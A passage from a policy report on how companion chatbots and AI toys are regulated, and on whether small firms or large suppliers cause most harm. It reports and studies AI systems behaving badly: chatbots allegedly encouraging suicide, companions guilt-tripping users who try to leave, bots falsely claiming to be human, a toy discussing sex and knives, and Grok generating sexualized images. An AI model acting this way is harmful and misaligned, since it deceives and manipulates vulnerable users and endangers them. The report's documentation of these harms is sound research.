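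The FTC has alleged unfairness over non-financial harm before. In a case settled in 2025, it alleged that Aylo, which runs Pornhub, unfairly exposed users to child sexual abuse material and to sexual content published without consent. But much of that content was illegal in itself, unlike flirting with an adult. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* also interprets the Rytr decision as a sign that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. Some evidence may come from the FTC's study of companion chatbots, for which it ordered seven companies in September 2025 to provide information. The seven include Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, but none is a ten-person firm.

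The GDPR's duty of data protection by design can cover exploitative uses of data. The GDPR requires firms to use data fairly, and under the European regulators' joint guidelines on design, firms should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. A regulator could argue that a firm does this when its software searches a lonely man's old chats for something that will bring him back to the app. Firms that handle sensitive data on a large scale must also assess the risks to people in advance, and those risks can include psychological harm.

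But the regulator's case still has to be about data. The firm would process less data and have a better defense if it switched off the companion's memory. The goodnight message would still work almost as well, because it needs little more than the user's last few words.

The effect of a broad standard also depends heavily on who applies it. The FTC approved the Rytr order in December 2024 and, after control of the agency changed, set it aside a year later on the same complaint and under the same statute. In September 2026 it withdrew a policy that required health apps to warn users when their medical data had leaked, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. A small firm may find a detailed statute expensive to follow, but it can find out its duties by reading the text.

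### Washington and the state laws

Anyone who wants small firms to face only existing law has to address the companion laws that some states have already passed. The usual proposal is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

President Trump has tried to achieve this without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That argument is weak against companion laws. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) says that Section 5 doesn't itself override any state law, and that state consumer rules stand unless they truly conflict with it. An app maker can easily refer suicidal users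 to a crisis line without deceiving them.

Congress has more power to do this but hasn't used it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to override state AI laws and give AI firms a federal duty of care. That could replace several sets of state duties with a new national one rather than rely on existing law.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their general laws, rules for deployers and protections for minors. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now also wants states to keep any law more protective than the bill.

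In its current form, the bill would threaten frontier rules such as SB 53 far more than it would threaten laws on companion chatbots. The ten-person firm could claim to be a developer because it fine-tunes a model, and argue that California's yearly report on crisis referrals is a kind of incident reporting. It would probably lose, because it is also a deployer in the American sense of the word.

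## Are the harms really concentrated in small firms?

Most of the lawsuits over the best-known deaths linked to chatbots are against OpenAI, which runs the most widely used chatbot, or Character.AI, which reported more than 20 million monthly users by 2024. None of those deaths involved a ten-person firm. If large companies cause most of the harm, new duties for small app makers would leave most of it unaddressed. Nobody appears to have measured small firms' share of the harm directly, and the evidence is easy to misread because people use different measures: the number of harmful products, the number of people harmed, or the risk to each user.

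### Products, people and risk

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose 300 small companion apps have 20,000 users each, and one user in 10,000 is seriously harmed each year. Suppose also that one large chatbot has 900 million users, about ChatGPT's weekly audience in early 2026, and one in 500,000 is seriously harmed each year.

| | 300 small apps | One large chatbot |
|---|---|---|
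| Harmful products | 300 | 1 |
| Users | 6 million | 900 million |
| Yearly risk per user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| People harmed per year | 600 | 1,800 |

The large chatbot harms three times as many people as all the small apps combined, even though the small apps make up almost all of the harmful products and each is 50 times as dangerous per user. The small apps would have to be 150 times as dangerous per user to harm as many people.

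A parent deciding whether to allow an app needs to know the risk per user, while a regulator with five investigators may care more about the total number of people harmed. Each small app in the example harms two people a year, so hardly anyone outside the families of those harmed would notice a pattern.

### Incident databases don't record the size of the firm

Three public databases collect reports of harm involving AI: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their entries may be unproven. The AI Incident Database, for example, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. But according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably undercounts most kinds of harm.

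Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They used language models to identify the company that provided or deployed each system, and checked a sample by hand. In 6,771 incidents (75%), they found no company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

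Some very large companies aren't registered with the SEC, so it doesn't follow that small firms cause three-quarters of incidents. Registration shows roughly whether a company sells securities to the American public. OpenAI wasn't registered, and the researchers linked it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. TikTok, Anthropic and X had the next most incidents among unregistered companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with company filings.

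Someone could look up the headcount or revenue of every company in the data, though small private firms often publish neither. Other researchers haven't recorded the companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzes 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three databases, but its coding leaves out who provided or deployed the system.

Even a count of incidents sorted by firm size would be a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode and any lawsuits that follow as one incident, so one cruel reply and a leak of a million chats each count once. The databases also depend on news coverage, which favors large, English-speaking companies and sudden, alarming events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce anything to report. This gap is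 serious because dependence is one of the main complaints about companion apps.

People's own accounts avoid some of these problems. The Human Line Project, a support group, ran an online form for people who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of the reports. ChatGPT featured in 126 (68%), Character.AI in 15, Gemini in 8 and Replika in 1. Four reports described a suicide.

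The researchers point out that ChatGPT's lead may simply reflect its market share. A rough calculation supports them. There was about one report for every 7 million weekly users of ChatGPT and one for every 1.3 million monthly users of Character.AI, so the rate was about five times as high for Character.AI. But the audience figures come from different years, the reports are unverified, and 15 reports is a small number. Only people who had heard of the support group could report to it.

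### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to their complaint, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family how he felt, discussed methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

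Many similar cases have followed. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Four came from people represented by Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California with other lawyers. One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. Courts have grouped many of the California suits into one coordinated proceeding.

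Not all the deaths are suicides. In a case covered by Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on December 1, 2026, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

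State governments have also sued OpenAI: Florida in June, eight state attorneys general on October 14, and California on November 16. The eight mainly accuse the company of promising safety that its products lacked. They also argue that its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion were ways to manipulate users and build dependence. People make much the same complaint about AI girlfriends, but OpenAI is one of the largest model suppliers.

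Other well-known defendants aren't small either. In January 2026, Character.AI settled five lawsuits by families, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and another lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that small firms cause most of the worst harm. Families have produced long records of what the chatbots wrote, so the cases aren't just a product of publicity. ChatGPT also has so many users that even a tiny risk to each would mean many deaths.

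But lawsuits are a poor guide to what small firms do. American injury lawyers usually take a share of what they win, so they have little reason to sue Rudolf Fancsiki's two-person company in Romania. Journalists can interest far more readers in ChatGPT than in an obscure app. A grieving family may not be able to find out who made the app, especially if it has closed or changed its name. The market also changes quickly. More than a third of the companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025 had launched that year. The lawsuits give good reason to think that large companies are involved in serious harm, but they don't show that small companies are not involved.

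### Seven companies under the FTC's microscope

The FTC's 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots has the same bias toward famous names. The agency required seven companies to answer its questions: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, and only Character.AI mainly makes companion chatbots.

The FTC's questions would apply just as well to a small app maker. FKKS's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* says the agency asked how the companies make money from conversations, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they limit use by children and what happens to the personal information in chats.

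The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law. An agency that wants to learn about as many users as possible from a few sets of documents will choose large companies. So the list shows where most of the users are, which is a good reason to study those companies first, but it doesn't rank products by how dangerous they are.

Character.AI is hard to classify as small or large. It has had more users than almost any other companion app, but Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that it filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Its revenue was almost certainly far below $500 million, the threshold for the main duties in California's frontier law. A firm can therefore be large enough to feature in the best-known death cases but too small for the main duties in frontier rules.

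### Companion apps do worse in safety tests

Researchers can avoid the bias toward famous defendants by testing many chatbots on the same situations. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. An investigator posed as a teenager who was suicidal, had been sexually assaulted or was using drugs. Two pediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

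| | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Had a published policy on self-harm content | 47% | 100% |
| Median monthly visits | 1.8 million | 152 million |

Companions were between four and five times as likely as general assistants to respond inappropriately, but the typical general assistant had about 85 times as many visits as the typical companion. If the same share of visits to each involved a crisis, the typical general assistant would give about 18 times as many inappropriate responses. People may well confide in companions more often, but crises would have to make up about 18 times as large a share of companion visits for the totals to match. These figures compare one typical product with another, and there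 are far more companion apps than general assistants.

Later tests have also found that companion chatbots do worse on average than general ones. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* covers 960 conversations between public chatbots and simulated users, some with suicidal thoughts and others with an explicit suicide plan. Another model counted harmful behaviors, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging professional help. Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots.

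The scores behind that second average vary widely. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, but Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, the same as Replika. Grok's developer, xAI, is one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, so although money and expertise make safer behavior possible, they don't guarantee it.

Other studies have tested companions without comparing them with general assistants. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated nine kinds of vulnerable user, including people with depression and eating disorders. Replika often mirrored or normalized what they said about self-harm and disordered eating. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful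 or risky. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports a test of 29 chatbot apps with simulated suicidal users. None gave an adequate response, and 14 were completely inadequate.

The same review gives some evidence of benefit. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% (about 30 people) said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, and an app that helps some users in a crisis can still handle other crises badly.

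These tests are good evidence that companions carry a higher risk per conversation than most general assistants. They are much weaker evidence about small firms, because companion apps aren't necessarily made by small firms. Brewster and colleagues chose the most visited chatbots, and Character.AI and Replika are among the best-known companions. An app with 400 users, like Seewa AI, would not appear on such a list. It could easily be riskier than Replika, since its owner has no safety staff, or safer, if he rents a careful supplier's model and adds little to it.

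Tests of AI toys provide more direct evidence about small firms. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear called Kumma had told testers where to find knives and matches. In longer conversations it also discussed sexual practices. A little-known company, FoloToy, made the bear, but the bear ran on an OpenAI model. The findings show that at least one dangerous product was on sale, but the group tested only a handful of toys, so they provide little evidence of how many children encountered one.

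### "You're leaving already?"

Most of the evidence on manipulation also comes from popular apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described the companion grabbing the user's arm.

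| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. When Jessie simply wished them well, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When she replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When she pleaded that she existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

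Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished secret, and anger led people to send more messages after several of the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment measured one short, paid session, so it can't show whether such replies cause lasting dependence.

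Company size alone doesn't explain the differences between apps. Flourish, a wellness app, never manipulated the simulated user. The researchers' data contain only about 21,000 Flourish conversations over a year, which suggests that it is a small service. It is also a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and at the time of the study it was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras. How much a company earns from keeping users in the app may matter more than its size.

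There is still some reason to expect worse behavior from obscure firms. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more willing to quit the app and to criticize it to others. A company with a valuable brand has more to lose from such reactions than an owner who can relaunch under a new name. But nobody seems to have tested for manipulative goodbyes across a large sample of tiny apps.

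In November 2026, Phillips, a law professor at the University of Leicester, asked chatbots on several services whether they were human. Bots on Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid said they were, and one on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Another Nastia bot said it was "not quite human", and Pi, a general-purpose companion, said plainly that it was an AI. These few conversations can't show how often bots claim to be human, but they show that it happens on Character.AI, a very popular service, as well as on smaller ones.

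### Leaks of intimate data

The evidence against small operators is stronger for data leaks. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that two companion apps from one Hong Kong developer, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos on a server open to anyone who found it. The apps had roughly 400,000 users, so the leak contained more than 100 messages per user on average.

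An inexperienced developer can easily make this sort of mistake. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) describes an analysis of 159,041 apps built with Lovable, a service that lets people create software without writing code. About 4,000 of them, or 2.5%, exposed private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages. Most of these apps have nothing to do with romance, but someone who builds a companion app alone, as Noé Campo did, has to get the same security settings right with nobody to check them.

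Firms in the middle of the supply chain can expose the customers of many products at once. In October 2026, Cybernews found an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, which gives customers access to various companies' AI models. The folder held 17.6 million files, including customer-support logs for sex dolls and over 144,000 AI chats that contained personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). It also exposed business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Nobody confirmed that criminals had found the folder.

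Large companies leak intimate chats as well. In the same month, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* that Meta's new agent was exposing sensitive conversations to the public, who needed no hacking skill to read them. Users can also lose control of their chats without a leak. Bradbury (2026) explains in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* that if a court approves the sale of Character.AI, the buyer will get the chat histories of its adult users.

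So large firms leak data too, and one error at Meta could expose more people than hundreds of errors at small firms. But small firms are still a real part of the problem. Security researchers look for open servers without knowing who owns them, so their searches are less biased toward famous companies than lawsuits are. And a companion app's database is almost entirely private conversations, so even a small leak can do a lot of damage.

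### Nudification tools

Risk per user is the wrong measure for nudification tools, because the person harmed usually isn't a user. One boy with a subscription can turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes of every girl in his class.

For several years this was the clearest case of harm from small operators. Large suppliers generally tried to block such requests, and obscure websites sold what those suppliers refused to provide. Indicator, a publication about online deception, examined 85 of these sites in 2025 and found that together they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, or roughly 218,000 per site. The sites' operators can be very hard to identify.

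In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these figures from a sample, and "sexualized" covers more than fake nudes. Even so, one large company may have harmed more people in two weeks than many of the small sites did in a year.

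Small operators still run nearly all the products designed for nudification, and they are harder to reform because they would have no business left if they stopped making nudes. xAI, by contrast, restricted the feature within weeks, under pressure from governments, and still had a chatbot to sell.

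## What model suppliers and app makers can each prevent

xAI could restrict Grok within weeks partly because it trains the model and also runs the product. Many companion apps divide those jobs between two companies, so a safeguard that is easy for one of them may be impossible for the other.

### Which models intimate apps run on

No public register shows which model each companion app uses. The largest set of usage data comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled. Closed models, which developers can only rent, handled about 70% of all role-play on the service in May 2025 but 42% by late 2025, when open-weight models handled the majority.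 The researchers think open-weight models appeal to role-players partly because they often have looser content filters.

These figures describe companion apps only roughly. The role-play category also includes role-playing games, adult material and creative dialogue. An automatic classifier assigned the categories from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. OpenRouter also has no record of apps that buy access directly from a supplier such as OpenAI, or of apps that run a downloaded model on their own machines. Including the first group would raise the closed share, while including the second would raise the open share. Still, the data suggest that version B of the ten-person firm, which uses a downloaded model, is not a rare case.

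Replika is probably the most cited case of a small companion firm in trouble with a regulator, but it isn't just an interface to another company's model. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), a decision by Italy's data-protection authority, reports that Replika's owner, Luka, told the authority in March 2023 that it had designed its own AI models to answer users. Luka later said it refined its language model with users' ratings of replies and short snippets of their chats, after removing names and other identifiers. Luka may have started from someone else's open model, since a company can call a model its own without training it from scratch. Either way, it controlled both the model and the app, so its case can't show what a firm that rents a model can prevent.

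Toy makers are more open about which models they use, though their claims are not always reliable. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that the consumer group PIRG found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models. Other toy makers don't clearly say which model they use. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, mentions OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print, in a list of companies that may receive a child's information, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (2025).

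### Who can operate each safeguard

In the table, the second column applies to version A of the ten-person firm, which rents its model, and the third to version B.

| Safeguard | Supplier of a rented model | Supplier of a downloaded model | App maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Only before release | Can choose another model, or retrain a downloaded one |
| Filters on output | Yes | No | Yes |
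| Age checks | No, beyond guessing from the text | No | Yes |
| Crisis referral | Partly, through training | Partly, through training | Yes |
| Limits on memory and persona | Can forbid some personas and check | Can forbid them in the license | Yes |
| Retention of chat logs | Its own copies | Has none | Its own copies |
| Marketing claims | Can compare them with its terms | Can compare them with its license | Yes |

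Refusals are the supplier's strongest safeguard, because they are trained into the model, so every app that uses it gets them. But suppliers train their models mainly for adults. An adult may reasonably ask how to light a match, and nothing in the question shows that a five-year-old is asking. When the U.S. PIRG Education Fund ran FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear on a model from the French supplier Mistral, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match and addressed the tester as "little buddy". Only FoloToy could be sure that a toy would speak the model's answers.

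Refusals also tend to fail late in a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This is a problem for a product whose users may chat for hours.

A filter is separate software that checks a reply before the user gets it. In version A, either company can run a filter because each reply passes through both companies' systems. In version B, only the app maker or a company it hires can run one. OpenAI told the U.S. PIRG Education Fund that it gives its customers tools for detecting harmful content, but the group couldn't determine whether customers had to use them.

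An app maker can set a stricter filter because it knows its audience. Curio's toy rocket refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long chats, while Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did neither. Curio also appears to use OpenAI's technology, so the toy maker's work probably explains some of the difference. The testers couldn't find out exactly which models Curio used, so a difference in models may also explain some of it.

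Age checks are the app maker's job, since even in version A the supplier has no account for the user. Under pressure from the Italian authority, Luka put an age gate on every registration page and made anyone it turned away wait 24 hours before entering a new birth date. Its software also asked users to confirm their age again if they described themselves as under 18. A supplier could run this last check, which needs only the text, but not the other two. None of these checks would stop a child who lied about their age at registration and never revealed it later.

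Both companies can help with crisis referral. The supplier can train the model to detect suicidal talk and suggest help, but in version A the supplier may not know which country the user is in, and in version B it receives nothing. The app maker can choose the right crisis line and show the number outside the chat, where it stays on screen even if the companion's next message is flirtatious.

Memory and persona are mostly the app maker's choices. For example, when a researcher told the Miko 3 robot that his favorite color was blue and immediately asked it to name the color, it couldn't. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund thinks such a short memory may make the toy less engaging but also gives inappropriate topics fewer ways to come up. A romantic companion with the same limit would be hard to sell.

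In version A, the supplier receives the persona instructions with each message, so it can forbid child personas, for example, and look for violations. But it would struggle to set different limits for different people. Luka was able to restrict sexual conversations to people who were already active users on February 1, 2023, because it had a list of its users.

Each company can delete only its own copies of a chat. Version A may leave two sets of logs, while version B may leave only one unless the firm sends the chats to someone else. Suppliers can't control what a device collects. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher even though a mode that should have prevented new photos was on.

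The app maker also writes its own advertising, which a supplier can read. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG found at least five toys online that claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Google could have found the same listings without reading any conversations.

So the app maker has some control over every safeguard in the table, although it has little over a rented model's training. This supports putting the main duties on the app maker. The supplier's distinctive power is the ability to switch off a rented model.

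### The teddy bear that OpenAI cut off

OpenAI used that power against FoloToy, a small company in Singapore, in November 2025. In the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's tests, the company's $99 bear had discussed sex and brought up ideas that the testers hadn't mentioned. In one exchange, it described several kinks and then asked which would be the most fun to explore.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and promised a safety audit.

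FoloToy's bear, Kumma, returned to the market after about a week. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found that the web page where customers choose Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access. Days later, The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) reported that FoloToy said on its website that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports may be accurate, since FoloToy let customers switch between models.

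In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests that the advertising may have been false, that FoloToy may have opened an account under another name, or that it may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It might also have bought access through a reseller. OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy.

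The suspension was fast, but it followed a published report and didn't keep the toy off the market for long. OpenAI says it monitors its services for violations, yet it doesn't always know which toys use its models. In December 2025, PIRG found similar problems with a talking bunny from another company, Alilo. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had to investigate whether Alilo was using its service.

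A year later, in PIRG's tests for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice. But Alilo's bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, again gave sexually explicit answers. Losing access to OpenAI may have pushed FoloToy to improve Kumma, but so may the bad publicity. FoloToy also changed the available models and said it had strengthened its own safety rules, so it is impossible to tell which change improved Kumma.

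Part of the problem is that suppliers ask developers for little information before opening an account. When PIRG signed up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, the companies asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three suppliers' platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News lists the three as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic's questions didn't by themselves stop the testers from building the chatbot.

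OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets it at 18. OpenAI still lets several toy makers build products for younger children on its models. It says those companies are responsible for keeping minors safe, and it expects them to follow COPPA, the American children's privacy law. This is partly reasonable, because the toy maker controls most of the safeguards. But OpenAI could ask for evidence that those safeguards exist before it lets a developer put its model in a toy.

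### After the firm downloads the model

None of this works in version B, where the ten-person firm has no account that the supplier could suspend. The supplier can stop offering the model for download, but it can't take back copies that people already have. Its license may forbid romantic companions for children, but the supplier would have to find out about a violation and go to court. Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards.

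Other companies still have some control, most obviously those that rent out the machines the model runs on. Every open-weight conversation in OpenRouter's records passed through OpenRouter and whichever company was running the model, and both could refuse a customer. If an app maker instead rents bare machines and runs the model itself, the host ordinarily has no reason to look at the chats and would probably act only on a complaint.

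A ban by one host wouldn't stop the firm for long. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The firm could set it up with another host the same day, or run it on a computer in its office.

App stores are harder to replace because so many customers find apps there. A store can remove an app regardless of which model it uses, and it can give the app information about the user's age. But it relies partly on what the app maker tells it, and an age rating does little if nobody checks it. Luka told the Italian authority that it had listed Replika for ages 17 and over, the highest rating Apple allowed at the time. Replika was also available through a website, where Apple's rating had no effect.

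Amazon's recent treatment of AI toys shows some of what a store can do. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling them. Within ten days, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and said sellers of such toys needed its advance approval (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Walmart says it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. eBay had not followed Amazon's example.

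Amazon acted much faster than a legislature could, and it didn't need to know which model was in each toy. But it removed brands indiscriminately, including Alilo, whose bunny had failed two years running, and Miko, whose robot had improved. PIRG's testers found the Miko 3 less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation, and its chatbot could be turned off completely. Some other AI toys stayed on sale by mistake, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, and so did AI companions for adults. FoloToy was selling Kumma through its own website in 2025, and a ban by Amazon doesn't stop such sales.

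New laws in two states will cover such direct sales. California's ban on certain companion-chatbot toys for children under 16 starts on January 1, 2027, and lasts four years. New York's ban covers toys for children 12 and younger, starts on February 22, and lasts five years. Both bans apply to the toy itself, so a toy maker can't avoid them by changing suppliers.

Payment firms may have the most power over a website that charges for subscriptions. The ten-person firm can find another host in an afternoon, but if it can't take card payments, it will struggle to collect $12 a month from strangers. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub over reports of illegal videos, and within days the site took down most of its library. An app that earns very little has less to lose from being cut off, and sellers can ask for cryptocurrency instead.

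A card company also knows very little about how an app behaves. Its records show that a man pays for a girlfriend app each month, but not whether the app referred him to a crisis line when he needed one. Payment firms are therefore better suited to enforcing a simple ban, such as one on nudification tools, than to judging whether a lawful companion app is safe enough. Cautious firms will also drop legal erotic services that have harmed nobody.

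### A second company reading the chats

When a model supplier monitors a companion app, another company reads conversations that the user may think are private. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's work on AI toys, told Giella that what a toy records may go to the toy maker, probably to the AI company, and possibly to other companies after that. Luka listed using its own models among the ways it limited the use of personal data, and said it shared chats only with essential service providers bound to secrecy. Keeping chats from outside suppliers protects users' privacy, but it also prevents those suppliers from noticing if something goes wrong.

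Suppliers do most of this reading with software. OpenAI says it runs classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to help prevent harm to minors. A classifier needn't store anything, but someone has to decide what to do when it flags a message, and few messages come from people in real danger. Suppose the ten-person firm's 10,000 subscribers each send 50 messages a day, and 20 of those 500,000 messages come from someone in real danger. A classifier that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would flag 518 messages a day, 18 of them from someone in danger. If the supplier's staff read every flagged message, they would read about 500 harmless ones a day from one small app, many of them sexual.

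The supplier may well handle users' chats more carefully than the app maker. Noé Campo could already read every chat on Seewa AI, and a large supplier probably has better security than a man working alone. But if a supplier keeps chats from thousands of apps, a breach could expose many more of them.

Monitoring can be less intrusive than this. The classifier behind the OpenRouter study ran only on prompts from customers who had agreed to it in exchange for a discount, and it reported only totals for the whole service. Those totals can't show which app is harming people, but a supplier could count flagged messages for each customer without keeping the text. If the ten-person firm had ten times as many flags for self-harm as similar apps, the supplier could ask to see the firm's crisis protocol.

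Test accounts are even better for privacy. PIRG discovered what Kumma would say by buying one and talking to it, without reading any child's conversations. A supplier could test its customers' apps the same way before and after they go on sale. So could an app store, a payment firm or a regulator, and the test works equally well on a downloaded model. But a tester who chats for an hour probably won't discover what an app does to someone who uses it every night for a year.

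## Data-protection enforcement against companion apps

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has fined the makers of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. It also fined OpenAI over ChatGPT, but a court annulled that fine. These cases are the best test so far of whether regulators can deal with companion apps by enforcing existing privacy law.

### The order that took Replika offline

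Luka, a San Francisco company, owns Replika. According to a decision by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Luka promoted the app as a way to improve users' mood and calm their anxiety. Users could make their companion a friend, a therapist, a romantic partner or a mentor. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports and preliminary checks.

On February 2, 2023, the Garante's president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The app had no age filter, and some of its replies seemed unsuitable for children and other vulnerable people. Luka then blocked the app and the website in Italy.

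Luka asked the Garante to lift the order in March and again in April. In June it offered to give up sexual conversations in Italy. It proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic content, with the payment card requirement serving as an extra age check.

The Garante suspended the order on June 22, after 140 days, on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show Italian users an updated privacy notice before they registered;
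- put an age gate on every registration page;
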